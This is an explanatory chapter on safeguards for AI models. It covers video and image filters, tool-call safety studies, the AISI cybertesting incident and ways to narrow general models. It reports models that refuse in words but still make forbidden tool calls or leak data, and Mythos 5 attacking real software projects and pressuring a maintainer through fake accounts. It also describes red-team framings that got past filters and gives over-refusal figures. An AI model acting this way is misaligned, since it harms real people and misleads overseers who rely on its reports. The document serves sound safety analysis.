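A video takes at least a few seconds to generate, so software can run slower checks on it without users noticing much delay. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes checks before and after generation for the first version of Sora. Before generation, classifiers examined the user's text and any uploaded images or videos, lists of banned words blocked some prompts, and a language model rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures. After generation, other classifiers looked for nudity, violence, children and misuse of a real person's likeness, and could block the video before the user saw it.

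The child-safety classifiers checked two frames per second. At that rate, they would miss a forbidden image shown for only a tenth of a second four times out of five.

Two layers of filters also protect less than their separate success rates suggest. In a test with about 200 requests for nudity or suggestive content, input checks stopped 97.25%. Adding output checks raised this to 97.59%, a difference of about one video. If the output checks had caught the same share of the remaining requests, fewer than one request in a thousand would have succeeded. The requests that got past the first layer seem to have been hard for the second to catch too, although some of the resulting videos may have been tame.

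Stricter filters also block more of what the rules allow. OpenAI wanted Sora to reject uploaded photographs of real children but accept cartoons of children. On a test set of nearly 5,000 images, its classifier identified 97.9% of the images of realistic children and wrongly flagged 31% of those showing fictitious children. OpenAI accepted this error rate because it chose to be cautious about content involving minors.

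The outside testers OpenAI hired to attack Sora found ways around its filters. Medical and science-fiction settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added more. Testers also took the most worrying video the system had allowed and edited it further, reaching forbidden material that no single prompt could produce. A filter that judges each request separately is poorly suited to stopping this.

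Other harms depend on how people use a video afterwards. In OpenAI's example, a protest scene is legitimate in a drama but becomes disinformation if someone presents it as a current event. No filter can detect this when the video is made, because the video is the same in both cases. OpenAI therefore adds visible watermarks and hidden metadata that identify the video as AI-generated. These can help once the video is in use, but only if they survive copying and somebody checks them.

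### Image generation inside the chat model

ChatGPT used to send image requests to DALL·E, a separate model. In March 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that the new generator could draw on all of the chat model's knowledge. It could also transform uploaded photographs, produce photorealistic images, and follow detailed instructions, including instructions to add text and diagrams. Without safeguards, it could therefore alter a photograph to harm the person in it or draw instructions for making a weapon.

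Unlike Rho-1, ChatGPT still made a separate call to generate a picture, even though the same network now did the drawing, and OpenAI placed safeguards around that call:

- before the call, the chat model can refuse the request
- after the call, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded image, and can block generation
- once the image exists, further classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's rules check it before the user sees it

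OpenAI measured the second and third safeguards alone, then added the chat model's refusals.

| Test prompts | Forbidden output, filters only | Forbidden output, with refusals | Permitted requests refused, filters only | Permitted requests refused, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

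On the human testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the forbidden output that the filters had missed, but more than doubled over-refusal. On realistic prompts, the refusals had little effect on either. Surprisingly, the realistic prompts led to the most forbidden output, perhaps because the filters recognise prompts written as attacks more easily, though the three sets may also differ in other ways.

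The addendum also describes a looser rule on public figures. OpenAI had tried to stop DALL·E from depicting any of them, but it let GPT-4o depict adult public figures who had not opted out, subject to its rules on sexual, violent and hateful content. This allows images for satire and history lessons. But to enforce the new rule, software has to judge what each picture shows the person doing, whereas it can enforce a ban on all public figures with a list of names.

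### Grok and the editing of real people's photographs

A general image-editing skill applies any change a user describes to any photograph they supply. A clothes shop can use it to show one person in twenty coats, and others can use it to make a stranger appear undressed. In early 2026, many users of the social network X replied to photographs of women by asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the site, to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the edited pictures in public. Some of the photographs were of children. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

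A request to edit a photo can be harmful even if neither the photo nor the instruction looks harmful by itself. The photo may be an ordinary portrait, and an instruction to add a bikini would be unremarkable if the photo showed a shop mannequin. A safeguard has to consider the two together, and even then it can't determine from the image whether the person agreed to the edit.

A developer can avoid the problem by limiting what the model can do. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* says that at launch the company restricted all video uploads and uploads of images containing a photorealistic person. SecurityBrief UK reports that by March 2026 OpenAI had partly reversed this, letting users make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that they had those people's consent. OpenAI moderated these videos more strictly and watermarked any that users shared. The declaration makes it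 clear who is responsible, but someone who wants to humiliate a former partner can make a false one.

OpenAI's more recent image safeguards analyse an uploaded picture and the request together to look for malicious edits. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives results for prompts that the company designed to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of these prompts led to a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that a user would have seen.

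The last figure looks low partly because most of the prompts failed to produce anything forbidden. Among the prompts that didn't end in a harmless picture, 4.7% succeeded. This share was about 0.6% for sexual content but 22% for violent and non-violent wrongdoing, although the 22% is probably based on only a few pictures. The difference could be because nudity is visible in the image itself, while a diagram for committing a crime may look much like any other diagram.

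Pictures can also contain written answers, which a filter that checks only text would miss. OpenAI tested whether its image models could help with biological or computer attacks by giving them questions it had written for language models. It told the models to draw a page with their reasoning and a final answer, then graded that answer. The models stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability in both fields, but the company still applied the biological safeguards it uses for models above the threshold.

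### Tool calls that contradict a refusal

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. A call may have irreversible effects as soon as it runs, so safeguards on actions have to stop a harmful call before then. By contrast, people can ignore a harmful sentence, and software can delete a harmful picture before anyone sees it.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether a model that refuses in words also refrains from acting. They gave six models simulated jobs in six fields: medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each job came with four or five mock tools, such as one that retrieved patients' records. In seven scenarios per field, a user tried to obtain forbidden data. Five of the seven used jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) or similar techniques, and the other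 two were plain requests.

The researchers ran every scenario under three standing instructions: one neutral, one telling the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraging it to use its tools as much as possible. They also varied whether the request named the tools and whether software monitored or blocked the tool calls. They repeated each combination three times and collected 13,533 usable runs, plus 3,887 runs with legitimate requests for comparison. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls and searched the final replies for typical phrases to identify refusals.

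The table gives the results in the order neutral, safety and tool-encouraging instructions.

| Model | Made no forbidden call | Refused in words but made a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80%, 95%, 74% | 2%, 1%, 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31%, 73%, 16% | 21%, 7%, 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33%, 57%, 24% | 4%, 5%, 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21%, 38%, 50% | 4%, 7%, 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30%, 64%, 25% | 8%, 6%, 9% |
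| GLM-4.7 | 23%, 60%, 15% | 7%, 4%, 8% |

The figures on the right are low for some models only because those models rarely refused. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call alongside 211 of its 266 refusals (79.3%). With the safety instruction, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. A company that monitored its agent by checking its replies for refusals would have missed many forbidden actions.

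In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak and decided to follow good security practice, then requested four live passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would block the request if the user lacked permission. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but sent the real data in a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training on text affects what a model writes more than which tool calls it makes. This would fit Anthropic's explanation of why its Claude 4 models misbehaved with tools, but Cartagena and Teixeira did not examine the models' internal workings.

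Claude's lead came mainly from avoiding tools. It made no calls in 74% of neutral runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. It is also unclear when the models refused, because the researchers scored the reply each model gave after its last call. Some models may have retrieved the data, recognised it as sensitive and then declined to pass it on. That is still a violation if retrieving the data was forbidden, but it is less alarming than claiming to refuse while carrying out the request. Developers have since replaced all six models with newer generations.

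The most useful finding for operators is that software that blocks forbidden calls and removes personal data from tool outputs reduced leaks of personal data for every model, by between 6 and 31 percentage points under neutral instructions. The protection came from the software, since the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the test could have missed a change of less than about ten points. The main limitation is that the software checks each call separately. An agent could make two permitted calls, one for a list of patients and one for a list of prescriptions, and combine the results into information that the rules forbid.

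### An attack on real people during a test

A more serious case followed in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test. In the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had left internet access on and was running the model without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

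AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

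Here, as in *Mind the GAP*, a model's words were a poor guide to its actions. The simulations suggest that if an operator asked the model before each step whether the step would hurt anyone, the model could often answer correctly but would not reliably act on its answer. The question would therefore work as a safeguard only if separate software used the answer to block harmful steps.

Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, because someone who reads that the model believed it was in a simulation may dismiss its attack as a misunderstanding. They recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

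The test conditions were deliberately permissive, so the result of nine runs out of 43 can't be used to estimate how often the public version of a model would do this. The incident does show that the model's own restraint was unreliable once the outer safeguards were gone. AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. It improved its monitoring and isolation of models under test, and its cyber tests no longer provide internet access by default. A position paper from May 2026 addresses the related problem of stopping agents that are already running.

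### Robots

Developers need to know what kinds of output a robot model will produce before they can add safeguards to it. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on tasks that included answering questions about rooms, cooperating in a cooking game and controlling several types of robot. The models were GPT-5, a general model without special training for robots; π0, a robot model; and Magma, a model built for both software and physical tasks. None of them performed consistently across the tasks.

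π0's developers had started from a model that answers questions about images and trained it to control robots, replacing its text output with movements. To find out what remained of its language ability, Guruprasad and colleagues put its parameters back into the original design. It got almost no answers right and often just repeated the fragment "increa". In the cooking game, it kept choosing the same two of 36 possible moves, whatever was happening. Magma could still use language, but it often answered questions with coordinates instead of words. GPT-5 had the smallest errors in predicting robot movements, although the researchers had helped it by including the range and average of each movement in its prompt.

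The study measured ability and did not test whether the models would refuse dangerous instructions. But if training on movements can erase a model's ability to answer a simple question, developers have little reason to assume that a refusal learned from text would survive that training. Magma's errors pose a different problem, because a filter designed for written answers would not be able to evaluate coordinates.

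Some safeguards do not depend on what the model has learned. A limit on speed or force in the robot's controller applies to every movement, including ones that make no sense. But it does not stop a harmful movement that is slow and gentle, such as handing a child a bottle of bleach.

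## Making a general model narrower

Safeguards outside a model restrict how people can use its abilities, but the abilities remain. A developer could instead try to remove abilities from the model. A bank's mortgage assistant, for example, doesn't need chemistry, and if its model had no knowledge of chemistry, no jailbreak could make it explain how to produce a nerve agent.

Developers can remove a few abilities they consider dangerous, which improves restraint but leaves the model almost as general as before. Or they can keep only the abilities a product needs, which should also make the model easier to predict, because there are fewer tasks to test. In both cases, they want the narrower model to do its remaining tasks as well as the general one did.

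Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models at mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking, and that companies usually make a specialised model by fine-tuning a general one. They studied two possible reasons for this. Some narrow skills may be learnable only through broad training, and a trained network may not store its skills separately enough for anyone to separate them.

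### Learning a hard skill by way of easier ones

To study the first possibility, the team used an artificial task. The network receives a row of bits, each a one or a zero. The first few bits are switches, and each switch has its own group of the remaining bits. The network must work out whether the groups whose switches are on contain an even or an odd number of ones, a property called parity. It has to learn from examples which bits belong to which switch.

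Suppose two switches, A and B, are followed by the six bits 1 0 1 1 0 0. Switch A controls the first three bits and switch B controls the last three.

| Switches on | Bits that count | Number of ones | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 1 | 2 | Even |
| B | 1 0 0 | 1 | Odd |
| A and B | 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 3 | Odd |

A network that can already do the first two tasks can do the third by combining their answers, because an even number plus an odd number is odd. A network trained only on the third task has to find all six bits at once, because a rule that uses only five of them is correct half the time, the same as guessing.

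The main experiment used four switches and 64 other bits. Each switch had its own group of four bits, so each simple task depended on four bits, and the composite task, with all four switches on, depended on 16. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, each from a different random seed, on equal amounts of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. The team then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. These networks were trained on at least as many examples of the composite task as the successful ones, because that task made up only a fifth of the mixed training data.

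The successful networks had two hidden layers. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task, and those took much longer. Widening that layer to give the network about as many parameters as the two-layer version did not help (16 of 40 learned the task). This fits the explanation that the first layer solves the simple tasks and the second combines their answers. But even single-layer networks learned the composite task faster when the simple tasks were included, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

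The team calls the task "fairly contrived" and does not know whether real tasks produce effects this strong. In many fields a narrow model does well on narrow data. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to be trained on a library of text. The result shows that a narrow skill can require broad training, but not how often it does. Real data also has no labels marking which easy skills a hard one depends on. A developer who wanted to train a legal assistant on contracts alone could not easily tell in advance whether leaving out children's stories, for instance, would make the assistant worse.

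### Removing neurons from a trained network

If a skill needs broad training, a developer could train a general model first and then prune it, which means removing parts of the trained network. Pruning would be simple if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a layer.

To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and a composite. They then tried to keep the first composite task and remove the second. For each neuron they calculated how much the loss on the wanted task changed without it:

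score = | average loss without the neuron − average loss with it |

They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first. Accuracy on the task they wanted to keep soon fell, but another 1,000 training steps on that task restored it, even after quite heavy pruning. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so much of the machinery for it must have survived.

Even when the team pruned as much as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, a little retraining could often restore part of the unwanted one too. Some neurons mattered to both families of tasks. How entangled the two families were varied with the random seed, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted skill permanently. The pruned model would perform poorly on the unwanted task in either case, so a developer has to try to restore the skill to find out whether it is gone.

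A sparsity penalty made the separation cleaner. Before pruning, the team trained the network further on the wanted task with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum over all neurons of ‖w‖)

Here w is the list of weights attached to one neuron, ‖w‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum, and one with weights 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5. Reducing either length by 0.1 lowers the penalty by the same amount, so the weights of a neuron that contributes little to the task keep shrinking until they reach zero. With squared lengths, the penalty would fall by less and less as the weights shrank, so they would tend to stay small but nonzero.

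After 10,000 steps of this training, the team could prune more of the network without losing the wanted skill, and could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The penalty had moved the wanted skill into fewer neurons and erased what that skill did not depend on.

### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

The team then compared ways of making a small specialised model on more realistic tasks. One was recognising even digits in handwriting. The other was predicting the next token in Python programs, for which they tried three methods:

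- pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, and retraining it on Python
- distillation, which trains a new small network to imitate a larger one, here the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B
- training a new small network on Python alone

In distillation, the new network (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the larger network (the teacher) gives each possible next token. If the teacher gives "return" 70% and "print" 20%, the student learns that both are plausible, whereas the program itself contains only the token its author chose.

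Pruning worked best on both tasks. For a given model size, it needed much less Python data than the other methods to reach the same loss. On the digits, only pruning reliably reached 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The comparison doesn't count the resources used to train the general model, so it applies to a company that already has one or can download it.

The choice of which parts to remove made surprisingly little difference. In one test, the team removed half the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions of the vectors that pass between layers, choosing the ones scored as least useful. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the pruned model had regained the original's loss on Python, about 1.3. A model with the same number of parts removed at random reached 1.301. Removing the least useful parts was better at first, but retraining closed the gap. Evidently, the scores could not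 identify a distinct group of "Python neurons".

A model can therefore lose a large part of its network and keep its performance on a chosen task, which makes it smaller but not necessarily narrower. Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned language models could still do, which they list as a limitation. If random pruning preserves a model's skill at Python after some retraining on Python, it might equally preserve its skill at chemistry after some retraining on chemistry.

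They are also unsure whether a general model's ability is a large collection of separate skills or comes from a single general method of solving problems. It should be possible in principle to move the wanted skills into a small model if they are separate, but if the ability comes from a single method, a narrow model may never be as good. The small attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues traced in language models look more like separate skills, but they were very elementary.

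### Filtering hazardous text before training

Developers can filter a hazardous subject out of the training data so that they don't have to prune it from the model later. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter uses a list of terms such as "pathogen" to flag potentially hazardous documents, then a classifier scores the flagged documents and removes those above a threshold. Most documents contain none of the terms, so the slower classifier doesn't process them, and the filter adds less than 1% to the computation for training.

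The team trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did poorly on the hazardous subjects and showed no loss in other areas. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats to try to undo the protection. The models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

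This is the best result for any method of removing knowledge, but filtering has drawbacks beyond the cost of computing. It has to happen before the most expensive stage of development, so a developer who later finds a gap in the filter must either retrain the model or use a weaker method. Vaccine researchers also lose a useful assistant. And the protection covers only what the model itself knows. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could still use it because they kept the general skill of understanding technical documents.

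### Pictures of the same knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained text-only models. A multimodal model can also learn from scanned textbooks, diagrams, lecture slides and videos of laboratory work, which a text filter doesn't check.

Suppose that a training set contains a million tokens' worth of material on a dangerous technique, with 900,000 in ordinary text and 100,000 in scanned pages. A text filter that catches 99% of the ordinary text leaves 9,000 tokens of it and all 100,000 in the scans. Overall, it removes 89% of the material, and nearly 92% of what remains is in the scans. Improving the filter to 99.9% would only reduce the remaining total from 109,000 tokens to 100,900.

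It is harder to estimate how much a model would learn from the scans, because knowledge only partly transfers between modalities. Software can extract the words from a scanned page and run the text filter on them, but a video of someone setting up equipment may contain no words to filter.

A developer who attaches an image encoder to a carefully filtered language model has a related problem. Someone else may have trained the encoder on unfiltered pictures and captions, and its vectors may distinguish pieces of equipment that the language model never encountered in text. The language model would still not have learned what to do with that equipment, unless the training that connects it to the encoder included that information.

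Images also make it easier for users to give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks. Someone who owns the relevant book can photograph a page and ask for help with a step. If the result for text carries over to images, the model could use the instructions in the photograph. Filtering text should therefore stop a multimodal model from being a convenient source of dangerous knowledge, provided that few training images contain it, but it gives much less protection against someone who already has the instructions and needs help following them.

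### Unlearning, and copying the result into a new network

Developers who find a hazard after training can try unlearning. A simple version needs two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain, and trains the model to do badly on the first and well on the second:

total loss = loss on text to retain − c × loss on text to forget

The constant c sets how strongly the training pushes against the unwanted material. This training takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a new model, but it can suppress an ability without erasing it, much as the pruned parity networks failed at a task they could quickly relearn. Casper and colleagues reported in 2025 that even unlearning methods designed to resist tampering had withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when other researchers attacked them.

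How much this matters depends on who can change the parameters. If a company keeps its model on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, outsiders can't run those steps. Anyone with modest computing power can run them once the company publishes the parameters.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) presents a way to make the removal of an unwanted ability last. The method first applies unlearning to a model, then trains a new network to imitate that model's outputs. Because those outputs no longer display the unwanted ability, the new network does not learn it, even if some of it remains hidden in the first model's parameters.

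Training the student from a fresh network takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried starting from a copy of the unlearned model with random noise mixed into its parameters. More noise destroys more of the hidden ability but also more of the useful ones, which the student then has to relearn. At the strongest setting, on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the student resisted relearning the hidden ability as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data did. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as that model, and people needed to label only 0.01% of the training data. For a leading model, the computation required would still be enormous.

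Pruning looks less favourable in these results than it did in the Python comparison. It was more efficient than distillation because it reused the original network, but that reuse also allows unwanted abilities to remain. A developer who wants a small, cheap coding model has good reason to prune, but may need to use distillation if the model's parameters will be published and an unwanted ability must be gone for certain.

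### Declining everything outside a scope

A company can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to use it only for certain tasks. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis et al., 2024) compared ways of restricting models to narrow jobs, such as summarising text or judging whether a review is positive. It found that models given their scope in a standing instruction often still answered unrelated questions.

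One way to narrow a general model is to fine-tune it on normal answers to requests inside the intended scope and refusals of everything else. Yunis and colleagues also adapted a technique called circuit breakers, which acts on the vectors inside the network. For requests inside the scope, training keeps these vectors close to their original values. For other requests, it pushes them in unrelated directions, so the model can no longer produce a sensible answer. Circuit breakers restricted the model more reliably than ordinary fine-tuning when requests were of an unfamiliar kind or were written to get round the restriction. Combining the two methods often gave the best results.

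A scope limit could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. A model with 50 types of task and four types of input needed six million tests to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in every combination. If the bank limits its model to two tasks, both in text, it needs 60,000 tests for those tasks and another 30,000 using randomly chosen requests from outside the scope, to check that the model declines them. The total of 90,000 does not include any search for ways an attacker could get round the limit.

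A drawback of narrowing a model is that someone has to decide where its scope ends. A customer who asks a mortgage assistant how a divorce would affect a joint loan is asking partly about family law. A strict model will refuse that question, and a lenient one may also help a customer who writes, "My mortgage application needs a Python program." Training a model to refuse dangerous requests raises the same difficulty, but the borderline cases for scope are ordinary business questions, so mistakes are likely to affect far more people.

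### Generality as one of three sources of risk

More than a hundred researchers, company staff and officials contributed to a set of shared priorities for AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They think a powerful system can be made safer by limiting its generality, its autonomy or its intelligence, meaning its competence at a task. They consider systems with all three properties the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely competent but neither autonomous nor general. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be competent and autonomous, but they consider the risk of losing control of it negligible because it could only drive.

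They recommend limiting generality by filtering training data and by unlearning. They describe filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a published model, and suggest that competing companies share their filters, since none benefits from having weapons protocols in its data. They are more cautious about unlearning, which can make models safer but sacrifices some legitimate uses and has been persistently hard to make robust.

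In this argument, the car is safe because it has only one skill, but a language model that has unlearned virology can still write software, book flights and persuade people. Removing a hazardous subject reduces the harm that a malicious user could do with the model. It does much less to prevent a loss of control, which would depend on abilities such as planning and breaking into computers. Those abilities are harder to give up because they overlap with the skills that customers pay for in a coding agent. Methods that keep only chosen skills, such as pruning with a sparsity penalty, come closer to making a model as narrow as the car, but so far the evidence that they remove everything else comes from small networks doing artificial tasks.

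### Gemini Decision 1 and closed questions

A developer can also restrict a model's outputs without changing its knowledge. Google released Gemini Decision 1 in November 2026 for "fast, calibrated multimodal decisions" (Choi and Yu, 2026, *Gemini Decisions API*). A customer's software sends text, images, audio, video or PDFs with up to 1,000 closed questions about them (Newzroom dot Africa, 2026, *Google launches an API that quickly scores yes/no, multiple-choice and rubric questions*). The model returns probabilities for the possible answers to each question. An online marketplace could send a seller's video and ask whether it shows a weapon, which of twelve categories the product belongs to and whether the seller states a price.

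Gemini Decision 1 scores the options in a single pass instead of writing an answer token by token. A simple way to build such a model is to take a language model's next-token probabilities, keep only those for the permitted tokens, and rescale them to sum to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, rescaling gives "yes" 0.75 and "no" 0.25.

This restores some of the advantages of the hospital's mole classifier. Whatever the prompt, the model can't write a recipe for a nerve agent or imitate a customer's voice, because it has no way to output either. That is a firmer limit than a trained refusal, since it doesn't depend on the model recognising a harmful request. The customer loses drafts, explanations and everything else that takes more than a choice among options. A single pass also leaves no written reasoning to check.

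Limiting a model to closed questions doesn't remove its knowledge, and a patient attacker might still extract some of it. If customers can set the answer options, they could ask for a forbidden text one letter at a time, which would take about 2,000 questions for a page of 2,000 letters. A more practical method would probably be to have an unrestricted but less capable model draft many versions of a dangerous procedure and use the closed-question model to pick the most accurate, as the scorers used by Mañas and colleagues picked the best caption. A service that answers only closed questions may therefore still need to refuse some.

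Calibrated probabilities make such a model easier to predict, but only on average. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9, about 90% are correct. Those answers could include equal numbers about weapons and prices, with 98% of the weapons answers correct but only 82% of the price answers. The model can also still be asked any question, even though its answers are limited. If the marketplace adds a question about counterfeit handbags, it will have to test the answers on its own listings, as with a new set of captions for CLIP.

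## The case for specialised systems and the replies to it

A developer has to build a general model before narrowing it. Several researchers argue that some general systems should not exist and that developers should make more limited ones instead. They disagree about which limit matters most. Some want systems that do few tasks, and others want systems that know a great deal but take no actions. Both groups care mainly about restraint and the ability to stop a running system. Critics reply that limited systems will lose to general ones in the market, or that the controls around a model matter more than its breadth.

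### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

The research priorities from the Singapore meeting list autonomy, generality and intelligence, the same three properties that the physicist Anthony Aguirre had already set out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre defines autonomy as independence of action, and reserves the term AGI for a system that combines all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks nobody could control a superhuman version, because its overseers could neither understand nor predict it.

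In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same work, he calls systems with only one of the properties the least problematic. His examples are an auction bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and the Go program AlphaGo (intelligent). Systems with two of the properties, such as a brilliant general system that only answers questions, carry more risk and "will require major efforts to manage".

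Aguirre wants a guarantee for any system that acts on its own, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Estimating that probability by testing a general model can take millions of trials, so he hopes for mathematical proofs instead, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Today, engineers can prove only simple properties of short programs. He also admits that stopping short of AGI would delay some medical cures, which he considers a real drawback.

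The best-known reply is older than the proposal. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that competition pushes tools towards autonomy. A person who approves every step becomes the bottleneck as the AI gets faster. If the person takes a share h of the total time and the AI becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose an insurer settles a claim with five minutes of AI processing and five minutes of human review. Making the AI 100 times faster makes the whole process only 1.98 times faster, because the review still takes five minutes. A rival that uses the same faster AI without human review settles the claim in three seconds.

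Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as any tool.

The economic prediction has held up well in software, where the leading companies now sell agents and use them for their own research. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not the developer wanted that. But Google still released Gemini Decision 1, which only answers closed questions, so competition doesn't turn every tool into an agent. Branwen also compares agents and tools only on ability. An agent that can do everything a tool can, and more, can also fail in more ways, which is a disadvantage when the aim is restraint.

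To counter competitive pressure, Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, and strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. Under strict liability, developers pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they were not careless. In the insurance example, suppose dropping the review saves £5 a claim but leads to one £1 million disaster in every 100,000 claims. The expected damage is £10 a claim, so a developer liable for it would want the review kept. Branwen accepted that regulation and fear of disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expected competitive pressure to remain. Much of this dispute is therefore about whether governments can maintain such rules while their rivals advance rapidly.

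### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving up autonomy and keeping breadth. It divides agency into three parts: the actions open to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. It argues that people would lose control only of a system that had all three, so removing one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities. By the paper's definition, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities does not.

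The system would have two components. A world model proposes theories that explain the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory given the data) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose a laboratory robot is about to heat a mixture, and two theories explain past experiments equally well. One gives a 2% chance of an explosion and the other 40%. The average is 21%, so a safeguard with a limit of 5% would block the step. An ordinary network might have learned only the first theory during training and let the robot continue.

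Bengio and his co-authors also accept narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, if the agents' abilities and permitted actions are limited enough. They say a Scientist AI could check each action before an agent took it, but warn that several narrow agents might still collude.

The Scientist AI proposal limits a model's agency but not its breadth. A Scientist AI would answer questions on any subject, including how to design a biological weapon, so its developer would still need to test it widely and block some answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could also become part of an agent if someone wrote a program that repeatedly asked it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carried out the answers. They propose that a second Scientist AI screen questions and answers, but they concede that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

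It is also unclear whether anyone can build such a system at the scale of today's leading models. When the paper came out, researchers had tried the inference methods only on single-field theories short enough for small networks to write. And if Branwen is right that acting improves learning, a system that never acts will fall behind. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scientist can use predicted probabilities to choose informative experiments, so the system itself doesn't need to pursue any goal. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on hard research.

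### Drexler's services and the cost of training

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questions whether general intelligence has to belong to a single system. He describes a growing collection of AI services, each with limits on its task, budget and time. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything people wanted, and a single all-purpose agent would add no unique value.

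His main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation, and then stops. It may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but developers can optimise it for quality and low cost, which leaves no spare computation for anything else. A system can therefore have broad knowledge and still perform only one narrow task. Developers also improve the system separately from its use, so customers get a stable product tested for its purpose.

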